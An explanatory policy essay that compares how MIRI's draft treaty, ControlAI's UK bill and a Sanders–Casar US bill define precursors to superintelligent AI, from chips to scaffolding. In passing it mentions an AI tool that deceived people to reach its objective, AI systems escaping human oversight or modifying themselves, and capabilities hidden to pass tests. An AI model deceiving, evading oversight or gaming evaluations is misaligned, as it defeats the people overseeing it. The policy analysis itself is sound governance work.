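# Defining the precursors to dangerous AI: which chips, data centres, models, scaffolding and research count, and how long a definition lasts

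## What a precursor to dangerous AI is, and the terms needed to define one

A precursor to dangerous AI is a resource, capability, technique or line of research that materially helps someone build a dangerous AI system but is not itself such a system. Specialised computer chips are the usual example. Data centres, trained models and some kinds of AI research also qualify on most accounts. The term is used in the debate about whether governments should stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

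Nobody has built ASI yet, and a ban on the finished system would matter only once someone had, which people who fear ASI think is too late. International law has dealt with a weapon in advance before. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. Accidental creation is a large part of the worry about ASI, because nobody knows how much training would produce it. Drafters therefore write rules about whatever leads to the system.

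How far upstream a precursor can be depends on what counts as ASI, which the drafts define differently. Scher and colleagues mean an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, mean systems powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a US bill they announced in September 2026, sets a much lower bar, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, a lawyer could argue that some products now on sale are already ASI, which would make them banned systems rather than precursors. The term is also confusing because US officials have started calling AI in general "super intelligence", as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord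 ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) explains.

### Two definitions of a precursor

Leahy and Alfour write for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the extinction risk it sees in ASI. ControlAI also drew up the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Their 2026 essay opposes both a ban on new data centres in the United States and deregulation. They needed a word for what a data-centre ban restricts, since it doesn't restrict ASI itself, and they chose "precursors", which they define as the "tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources that are critical to the development of ASI".

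Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement as a text that governments could negotiate from. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, which published the draft in November 2025. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a book that year that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The agreement covers "dangerous AI activities", defined as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating ASI. The definition explicitly includes "precursor steps" as well as the final step.

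The draft has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* explains in plain language. The United States and China sit on an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Member states give up training runs above a fixed amount of computation, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that would advance general AI or undermine inspections. A state that sees credible evidence of an ASI project elsewhere may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, a targeted cyber or military attack. The aim is to postpone ASI until someone can build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also call their numbers guesses and admit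 that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

ControlAI's definition lists things, while MIRI's lists acts. An inspector can find and count things because they have owners and locations, but needs a witness or a record to establish that an act took place.

Neither definition would be much use to a court as it stands. ControlAI's version depends on the word "critical", which also describes electricity and linear algebra. In the essay itself, Leahy and Alfour consider only two precursors, AI systems now in circulation and compute (the capacity to perform calculations). Scher and colleagues avoid the vagueness of "critical" by referring to later articles that set the actual limits, which the Technical Body can amend. They also write that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating ASI. Inspectors therefore don't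 have to prove intent, but a careless hospital laboratory is treated the same way as a secret weapons programme.

Whatever a drafter picks will be a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger itself. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, calls a mismatch between the proxy and the danger "governance misspecification". One of its examples is American export controls in the 1990s. Officials set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations a second, then had to revise it six times within a decade as ordinary machines exceeded it.

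### From a chip to a working agent

To see a drafter's options, suppose a bank wants an AI agent that finds faults in its payment software and repairs them overnight.

The agent runs on AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government can control the sale of the machines or the chips. The United States did both in October 2022, when it barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and the advanced equipment for making them, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It has since allowed the sale of some chips under licence, including NVIDIA's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

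A developer then buys or rents many chips and connects them inside a data centre to form a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one task. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* puts the largest sites of 2025 at hundreds of thousands of chips, with each chip drawing about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can find such buildings, and a government could require their owners to register them, admit inspectors, or keep them below a certain size.

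Besides hardware, the developer needs data (for the bank's agent, mostly text and computer code) and an algorithm, which covers both the structure of the model and the method of training it. Rules at this stage would have to govern what research people may do, publish or share. They would be the hardest to enforce, because a good idea can be sent in an email.

The next step is training, in which the cluster processes the data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. Engineers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and drafts that confuse the two are meaningless. A government could ask to be notified of any training run above a given FLOP count, require approval for it, or ban it.

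Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so a lawmaker might require developers to guard the weights closely or not publish them. Once copies have spread, a limit on training affects the model only if somebody trains it further.

Developers do train it further, and they call this post-training. Our bank's model might study examples of good repairs, then practise on thousands of broken programs and receive a reward for each one it fixes (reinforcement learning). Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such enhancement typically takes much less compute than the original training. By 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that capability improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A rule aimed only at the initial training run therefore covers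 a shrinking share of what makes a model capable. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for post-training, which applies to any model that existed before their agreement took effect.

Then the bank uses the model. Each use is an inference, in which the model computes an output from an input without changing its weights. One inference takes very little compute compared with a training run, but Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already consumed most of the world's AI compute in 2024 because so many people were using AI. Inspectors could check what a data centre's chips are running, but Scher and colleagues mostly avoid restricting the use of existing models because they think policing inference would require more invasive measures.

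A model that only answers questions can't repair payment software. It needs scaffolding, the surrounding program that lets it open files, run tests, keep notes, retry after a failure and hand parts of the job to other copies of itself. Adding scaffolding gives the bank its agent without changing the model's weights or requiring new chips. A government that wanted to intervene at this stage would have to regulate what the finished system can do, or what its developer must do about those capabilities.

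Most proposals concentrate on the start of this chain. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included several OpenAI staff, give four reasons for choosing compute. Outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, anyone can measure computing power, and a few firms control the supply. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to control because they are easy to copy. The group also cautions that training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and that some narrow models are dangerous despite needing little of it.

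### Why the inputs are hard to ban

Every link in that chain also has other users. Leahy and Alfour list some: armies in Ukraine and in the US conflict with Iran, biologists who use the protein-structure program AlphaFold, mathematicians, and most people who write software. Technology that can serve both harmless and harmful ends is called dual-use. AI is dual-use even at the level of hardware, which makes a definition harder to draft, because the same chips train tumour detectors and frontier models.

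In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect "sensitive technology", which VOA reports as covering goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and the inputs used to produce them. That list is close to ControlAI's list of precursors, but its purpose is nearly the opposite. The signatories want these things to keep moving between friendly countries, and want to keep them from thieves and smugglers.

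So the common compromise is to ban the end product and monitor the inputs, as ControlAI proposes. Scher and colleagues go further on training and research but still exempt narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They also borrow the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise that members keep the peaceful benefits. They admit that a country lawfully holding thousands of AI chips could abandon the agreement and race for ASI at short notice, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time to balance political viability with effectiveness and to preserve the safe use of existing models. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce the rules, would still stop a rogue state, but this would depend heavily on how fast other states reacted.

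### Four strengths of control

"Regulating precursors" can mean anything from a form to fill in to a prison sentence. Four words need keeping apart.

| Control | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The activity stays legal, and an authority learns of it through reports or inspections | The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which made developers report very large training runs |
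| Licensing | Nobody may act without permission in advance | NVIDIA's sales of H200 chips to China |
| Restriction | The activity is legal only within limits of size, place, method or recipient | The rule in Scher and colleagues' draft that larger chip clusters must sit in monitored facilities |
| Prohibition | Nobody may do it at all | The ban on ASI in Sanders and Casar's bill |

Labels in drafts can mislead. Scher and colleagues have a "Monitored Threshold" for training, but a run above it needs a licence, since it cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing. Sanders and Casar's "pause" on advanced AI is a prohibition that lapses once a new federal agency has its rules in place.

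The difference between monitoring and licensing matters because they raise different objections. Monitoring alone doesn't stop a project, and the reports it collects are a target for spies. Licensing can stop a project, but critics cited by Sastry and colleagues expect it to shut out competitors, centralise power and let the largest firms capture the regulator.

### Who wants precursors controlled, and who does not

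People who want international restrictions share the premise that ASI would endanger everyone, wherever it was built. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before another warning shot. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits are practical, since rules can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified and independently audited.

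They disagree about sequence. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI at home immediately and pursue agreements abroad. Leahy and Alfour support a unilateral ban on ASI itself but regard a unilateral ban on data centres as disarmament, since China would have no reason to follow. They want commitments on precursors that bind only once enough countries have joined. Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research as well as chips, because better algorithms would otherwise let ever smaller clusters do the same work.

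The toughest critics of Scher and colleagues worry that a body that tracks chips, approves training and interviews researchers would suit an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. The strength of this reply depends on its forecast. It may persuade readers who expect ASI within a few years, but those who doubt that ASI is coming at all see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for a speculative gain.

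Others would put duties on developers and leave the inputs alone. The purest form of this approach is transparency, in which developers tell the government what they are training and what their safety tests found. The 2023 executive order worked this way. Before it, Sastry and colleagues note, the US government typically learned of an advanced model from the public announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July 2026, would go further. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), companies would have to report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown.

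Supporters of restriction answer that these duties come late. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model is dangerous to run, governments must control its use as well as its training. Transparency rules still have to specify which developers must report, even though they look easier to draft because they seem to need no definition of a precursor. The 2023 order specified developers by the amount of computation in a training run, which is itself a precursor measure.

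A third camp thinks such controls are premature or harmful. VOA reports that President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that the technology needs watching. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which G20 ministers agreed in September 2026, emphasise prosperity and new jobs, and Forkast reports that they advise against creating new regulators specific to AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the G20 meeting that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". More than 80 countries, including China and the United States, had already signed a non-binding declaration in New Delhi, which MeriTalk interpreted as a shift towards voluntary safety measures.

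The administration has a serious argument for rejecting global regulation. Early in a technology's life, nobody understands it well enough to choose the right legal terms, a problem that *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the Collingridge dilemma. A wrong term is then hard to remove once it is in statute. Controls can also backfire. Some analysts think American chip controls sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, while others reply that China had begun those efforts long before. Even so, the administration already controls precursors for reasons of trade and national security. It decides which chips China may buy, and it signed the November declaration on sensitive technology.

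## Choosing the test: inputs, capabilities or research aims

A legislature that decides to control precursors still has to say how to recognise them. The bank's repair agent, for example, runs on AI chips, took a known amount of computation to train, and can find holes in software, and its developer may have let other AI systems do some of the research behind it. A drafter could base a legal test on any of these facts, and the agent would be a precursor under some tests but not others.

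### Six possible tests

The simplest test is a named list. If a regulation gives a chip's model number, a customs officer can check the label and nobody can claim to have misunderstood. But a list misses anything its drafters didn't know about, and the same rule applies to a listed chip whether it is in a hospital or an AI laboratory.

A threshold based on a measurable quantity, such as a number of chips or a FLOP count, is easier to apply to new products, because next year's chips will also have a measurable speed. It also exempts small users. A court needs only arithmetic to apply it, if the inspector has an accurate meter reading or training log. But training compute is only a rough guide to ability, as Sastry and colleagues cautioned. A developer with better algorithms may therefore stay below the threshold with a model more dangerous than some above it.

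Drafters can also define a precursor by its function, with a phrase such as "essential input to". This would cover a new kind of processor that no list mentions, but it would also lead to disputes. If either of two kinds of chip will do the job, then strictly speaking neither is essential, and a court would have to hear engineers on both sides before deciding whether the law applied.

A capability test measures what a system can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network without human help. It covers a small, cheap but capable model that falls below a compute threshold, and excludes an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. However, inspectors can only run the test after a system has been trained, and the result depends on their skill. A model that breaks into a network has proved it has the capability, but one that fails may still have it if the testers prompted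 it badly.

A rule about research objectives applies much earlier, since a team has an aim before it has a system. It also covers projects that fail, and courts have long experience inferring purpose from plans, budgets and messages. But it does not cover accidental discoveries, and it gives researchers a reason to describe their aims in blander language. It also comes closer than the other tests to punishing people for what they want to find out.

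The last option is to forbid the feared outcome itself, such as a system that could overpower the government, however it is built. In principle this definition covers every dangerous system, but an inspector would struggle to apply it because the surest proof that a system can overpower the government would come only after it had done so.

### The UK bill's three classes

Real drafts mix these tests. The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* uses all six. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the group. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September. The definition of ASI hardly changed in between, though "capabilities" in the May draft is "capability" in the September wording quoted by Pinsent Masons.

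That definition is an outcome test. It counts any AI system as ASI if the system can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The test doesn't compare systems with human intelligence, so a system that outperformed every living mathematician would not be ASI if it couldn't also defeat one of those institutions. A system that was exceptionally good at hacking might qualify even if it was poor at conversation. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also championed, similarly defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Sobel wants the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and he has joined a coalition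 of more than 125 parliamentarians who see it as a national security threat.

The draft then sorts precursors into three classes and attaches a different control to each.

| Class | What belongs to it | What the law would do | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor resources | Measurable, essential inputs on the Home Secretary's list, which must include compute | Monitoring: suppliers record and report who gets how much | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
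| Precursor skills | Abilities whose growth suggests that a system is nearing ASI; the list must include cyber attack, manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology | Restriction: developers take prescribed precautions against improving these skills | A fine, up to an amount or a share of turnover that the Home Secretary sets |
| Precursor accelerants | Research objectives that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible; the list must include automated AI research | Prohibition | Up to life in prison; for a company, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

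A resource must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput, be an essential input to a process that materially contributes to ASI, and be on the Home Secretary's list. A cloud company can check the list, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding what is "essential". The first two conditions limit what the Home Secretary can add. Electricity or training data could qualify, but a clever algorithm probably couldn't, because people don't measure algorithms by throughput.

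No amount of compute is unlawful in itself under these provisions. The Home Secretary designates suppliers, starting with the largest. Each designated supplier keeps a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one gets and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. It also regularly reports its total capacity and its biggest recipients. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a customer it suspects of using compute for an offence under the Act, much as banks report suspicious payments. This works best when supplier and user are different companies. A developer with its own data centre could have to declare its capacity, but its customer register would reveal little because it mainly supplies itself.

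The skills are the most original part of the bill because they treat one capability as the precursor of a more dangerous one. A skill qualifies if growing proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity to an ASI system". For example, a system that gets steadily better at hacking without help may be on the way to defeating the intelligence services. The system must be able to use the skill independently, which means that any human involvement is nominal, amounts to following the system's directions, or is otherwise too slight to count as real control.

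Some of the four definitions are much tighter than others. Manipulation means getting people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public, and it excludes conduct that human-rights law protects as free expression. The definition of acquiring money is looser. It covers any system that can independently obtain enough assets, credit or revenue to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", with no minimum amount. An AI that runs a small online shop and pays its own hosting bill would seem to qualify already. High-risk technology ranges from nuclear weapons to vehicles capable of causing physical harm, and the definition covers procuring them as well as designing them, so an aggressive prosecutor could cite a purchasing agent that orders delivery vans.

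The bill targets improvement in a skill, as these definitions would be absurd if merely having the skill were an offence. Developers must take the precautions the Home Secretary prescribes, such as filtering the training data and making sure reinforcement learning doesn't reward the skill. They must also watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. An improvement is "material" if a qualified evaluator would call it a meaningful increase.

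The duty to watch for carry-over would matter to the bank, because the bank's developer wants a model that finds and repairs faults, and training it to find faults also trains it to find ways in. A developer that ignores the prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and faces a fine. If a prosecutor can show that the developer designed the training to improve hacking, the same work counts as facilitating the development of ASI, and an individual can go to prison for life. Recklessness carries the same maximum. If the work has materially improved a skill, the court presumes a substantial risk of ASI and asks whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. On conviction for either form of facilitation, the court must also confiscate the relevant models, data and hardware, and normally order their destruction.

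A security firm that trains a model to attack its clients' networks with their consent would be worse off than the bank, because it does intend the improvement. The consent might not help, since the model could also break into networks without permission, and the bill rules out good intentions as a defence.

An accelerant is an objective, and the bill makes it a crime to work on one intentionally. The only one that the Home Secretary must list is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI with little human direction. A company that tried to automate its laboratory could be guilty even if it failed. If a system unexpectedly turned out to be good at research, nobody would yet have committed this offence, although putting the system to work might be an offence.

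The May draft has some errors that matter in a chain of definitions like this. The clause that fines developers for ignoring precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment, so read literally, the fine applies to nothing.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Private members' bills usually fail without government backing, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted the day before Sobel presented his. Figueiredo (2026) then reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider the bill the "right approach" and would not support it, but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, had taken a similar position in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).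 He described "considerable debate and uncertainty" around ASI, accepted that the possibility must be taken seriously, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on the evidence. Given this uncertainty, the government will not want to attach a life sentence to the concept.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar define ASI mainly by comparison with people, and they changed the comparison within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The new wording eases the worry that some products now on sale are already ASI, because a system that only equals people no longer counts. A court would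 still need to know which people and which domains to use. If an AI is better at medicine than the average adult but worse than a specialist, somebody has to decide whether it exceeds human performance in medicine, and then make the same judgement in other domains to establish whether it does so in most of them. Alternatively, a system counts as ASI if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. That part of the definition resembles the British outcome test.

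The early summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Without such a phrase, a developer could stop one step short of ASI and sell the last step separately, even if that step were only post-training or scaffolding. But "easily" has no fixed meaning. A modification that takes an engineer at a leading laboratory a weekend may be impossible for a university department, and it becomes easier for everyone as methods spread. A model that was lawful when its developer published the weights could become ASI in law because a stranger wrote a better scaffold, and the developer could not recall the copies. The definition in the press release of 23 September has no such phrase, though a press release need not repeat every clause of a bill.

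Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

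These characteristics look like ControlAI's skills and accelerants, but ControlAI would require developers to avoid improving a dangerous skill, while Sanders and Casar would ban the system that has it. ControlAI treats automated research as an aim, so its offence can cover a project that fails. The American bill treats self-modification as a capability, so its ban can cover a system that nobody intended to be able to modify itself.

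Deception is a difficult capability to include in the test because AI systems can already deceive. Pinsent Masons mentions a recent disclosure about a tool that resorted to deception to achieve its objective. In ControlAI's draft, deception counts only when it leads people into serious harm. Without a similar limit, a ban on systems that can deceive would cover a large part of the industry's current output, and the sponsors don't claim to want that. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

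Its prospects are no better than those of the British bill. It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

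### Whether anyone can obey a ban on an outcome

The main objection to defining a ban by its outcome is that a developer cannot know in advance whether it is breaking the law. The nuclear comparison is flawed here, because people who build a bomb know that they are building one. A laboratory can't be certain what an AI system will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. If a training run starts in January and tests in June show that the system is ASI, the forbidden activity began in January. The objection has legal weight in the United States, where courts strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow.

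ControlAI's wording is also difficult to apply because it depends on the strength of the authorities as well as that of the system. If the police secure their computers, a system that could have defeated them last year may no longer be ASI, even though the system has not changed. Developers cannot look up how well the intelligence services could resist an attack, because the officials who know are very unlikely to publish it.

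The objection is weakest against people who set out to build ASI, since they know their own purpose. But a company that announces it is building superintelligence could still argue that it means a brilliant, obedient assistant. Obedience would not exempt the assistant from ControlAI's definition, which is based on what a system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. However, the prosecution would probably have to prove that the company intended the system to have the abilities in the definition.

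For everyone else the British bill relies on recklessness. Criminal law often requires people to judge a risk when they can't know the result. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend has driven dangerously even if the road turns out to be empty. But drivers have a century of accidents to learn from, and nobody has any such experience with ASI. ControlAI tries to make up for this with regulations that prescribe precautions, which at least give a careful developer a list to work through. If a developer ignores those precautions and this has a material connection with the risk, the court will find the developer reckless unless there is evidence to the contrary.

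However, the list does not guarantee safety from prosecution. The court must also consider any warnings the developer ignored and any further precautions it took. The court gives no credit for measures meant to manage an ASI after someone has built it.

Other provisions soften this. Individuals, but not companies, have a defence if they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A self-reporting scheme would encourage people to report accidental results. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction when a system's skill approaches a level that threatens national security, even if no one has broken the law. A direction names one developer and specifies what it must stop doing and for how long, so the developer need not interpret the definition of ASI.

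Sanders and Casar would handle the uncertainty through licensing. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans to the new department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Officials can't predict the result of a training run any better than developers can, but a firm with approval at least knows what it is allowed to do.

A supporter of either bill could also reply that some uncertainty is useful, because a prudent company that doesn't know exactly where the line is will keep well away from it. This is coherent for anyone who believes we might not recover from the first mistake. But the uncertainty also discourages harmless research near the line, especially at small firms that can't afford much legal advice, so the argument will appeal mainly to people who already think the danger is high.

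### When a proxy stops tracking the danger

A drafter who wants certainty will use a proxy instead of the outcome. This leads to governance misspecification, in which everyone obeys the rule but the danger still grows.

Sanders has tried a proxy as well. In March 2026 he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate for a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed safeguards on AI. The rule would be easy to police, since anyone can see a building going up. But developers could keep training models in existing data centres, while a new site with a harmless purpose might have to wait. By September Sanders was defining superintelligence by what it can do.

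Some proxies last for decades, such as the 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in a laboratory. The Warnock committee on in vitro fertilisation proposed it in the 1980s, when scientists could not keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. Westminster Brief records a House of Lords debate in which one speaker recalled the committee and saw superintelligent AI at the same early point. The 14-day rule is a good precedent for acting early, but a poor one for choosing a number. Days are easy to count, and the limit has stayed close to its purpose because embryos develop at the same pace now as they did then. The computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so a computation threshold in an AI law starts to go out of date as soon as Parliament passes it.

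ControlAI's skills could fail in a less obvious way, because the bill uses them as a warning and also requires developers to limit them. The emergency directions and the government's contingency plans both depend on a skill approaching a dangerous level. If developers succeed in limiting the skills, scores for hacking and manipulation could stay flat while the system's general ability keeps rising, and nobody would be warned. A defender of the bill can answer that a system that really cannot hack or manipulate is safer, whatever else it can do. That is fair if the ability is gone. But if the developer has only hidden it, further training might bring it back, and the developer may not know whether the ability is gone or hidden.

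The draft does guard against developers suppressing a capability just to pass the test. Inspectors may test a system themselves, without the company watching or recording, and may forbid the company to keep the details of the test. Training a model to pass a test is much harder when nobody outside the inspectorate has seen it. The Home Secretary may also set scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, but never as conclusive evidence, so a developer can't settle the question with a low score. Before imposing any precaution, the Home Secretary must tell Parliament which danger it addresses and how it is supposed to help, and must then review that reasoning at least every six months. Somebody would be most likely to notice during these reviews if a precaution no longer served its purpose.

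All of these repairs bring back some of the uncertainty the proxy was meant to remove. Secret tests and inconclusive scores protect against gaming by leaving developers unsure where they stand, which is also unpleasant for honest developers who want to know the rules. The amount of uncertainty acceptable in a law depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. A crude proxy is good enough for a reporting duty, where a mistake usually means an unnecessary form, but not for a crime punishable by prison. By that standard, ControlAI has matched the test to the penalty well for compute and badly for automated research, where a possible life sentence depends on phrases such as "to a substantial extent" and "material autonomy".

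A legislature could keep the prohibition and make it less unfair by reserving the heaviest sentences for people who ignore a written order to stop. The May draft does the reverse, setting a maximum of two years for someone who defies an emergency direction and so knows exactly what the law requires.

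## Defining the chips and the equipment that makes them

The bank's developer needs chips before it can train anything, and most drafts set their first numerical thresholds for chips. A customs officer inspecting a crate of processors needs a way to tell which ones the definition covers.

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. A graphics processor (GPU) is faster at this than an ordinary computer's central processor because it does thousands of simple multiplications at once, while the central processor does a few complicated things in quick succession. NVIDIA developed its GPUs to draw video games, and researchers later found that the design suited neural networks too. The company has since added circuits that do little except multiply tables of low-precision numbers, and given its data-centre chips very fast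 memory and fast links to one another.

All of these features come in degrees. NVIDIA's gaming cards contain the same kind of multiplying circuits, and phone processors contain small ones for jobs such as sorting photographs. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that companies now design their most advanced training chips specifically for AI. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, backers of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on monitoring exported chips, stress that it covers only GPUs for AI data centres and not gaming cards. That distinction fits the products on sale, but a good gaming card differs from a data-centre chip mostly in its memory and connections, and a manufacturer can change both.

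### Purpose, process or performance

A drafter can define an AI chip by what it is for, how finely it is made, or how fast it works. The draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, uses the first two. It defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It also has a wider category, "advanced computer chips", for anything made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. "28-nanometre" names a manufacturing generation that reached the market around 2011, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space.

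The wording about purpose is close to what engineers mean by an AI chip, and it would cover kinds of processor that haven't been invented yet. Its weakness is the word "primarily", since a company can describe the same chip as a graphics product in one brochure and an AI product in another. The treaty's drafters tried to prevent this by listing GPUs and other types of processor by name, and by adding that the term may include hardware that people can "effectively" repurpose for AI. That addition covers most of what "primarily" would otherwise exclude. The drafters concede in a bracketed note that an annex would have to be more precise.

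Inspectors can check a manufacturing process from factory records without having to judge anyone's intentions. But the 28-nanometre threshold covers chips in nearly every phone and laptop, and in many televisions and cars, so it works better for classifying factories than products. A factory that can't make 28-nanometre chips can't make anything like an NVIDIA H100, so inspectors only need to visit factories that meet the threshold.

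Performance is the measure American export controls use. Their unit is Total Processing Performance (TPP), and the draft treaty has adopted it:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

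Multiplying by the bit length stops a change of format from altering the score much. The H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but each counts for half as much. The formula excludes "sparse" speeds, the doubled figures that NVIDIA advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its size in H100-equivalents. *If Anyone Builds It* rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion operations per second and so gets 15,840. The 0.1 per cent difference matters only when a company designs a chip to sit just under a limit, which companies do.

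The table applies the three wordings to NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, a phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a chip that computes with light. For performance it uses 4,800 TPP, the main American threshold since 2023.

| Wording | Gaming card | Phone processor | Optical AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed primarily for AI | Unclear: NVIDIA built it for games, but owners can repurpose it | Probably not, though part of it exists only for AI | Yes |
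| 28 nanometres or finer | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| At least 4,800 TPP | Yes, at about 5,300 | No, at 280 | Depends on how officials count |

Gaming cards are an awkward case for a performance rule. NVIDIA had to stop selling the RTX 4090 in China after the 2023 rule and brought out a slightly slower version that scored below the threshold of 4,800. Since the same money buys more performance each year, a fixed threshold will cover more and more gaming cards.

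The optical chip causes different problems. It multiplies by passing light through components that dim it by a set amount, so its values are brightnesses, which have no bit length until electronics convert them. A drafter would have to add a rule for choosing one. Manufacturers also often make optical parts on processes older than 28 nanometres, because a channel for light has to be much wider than a transistor. Under the draft treaty, AI chips are a subset of advanced computer chips, so a lawyer could argue that an optical chip made on an old process is not an AI chip, however good it is at AI. Adding "regardless of process" to the definition of AI chips would fix this.

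### What Total Processing Performance leaves out

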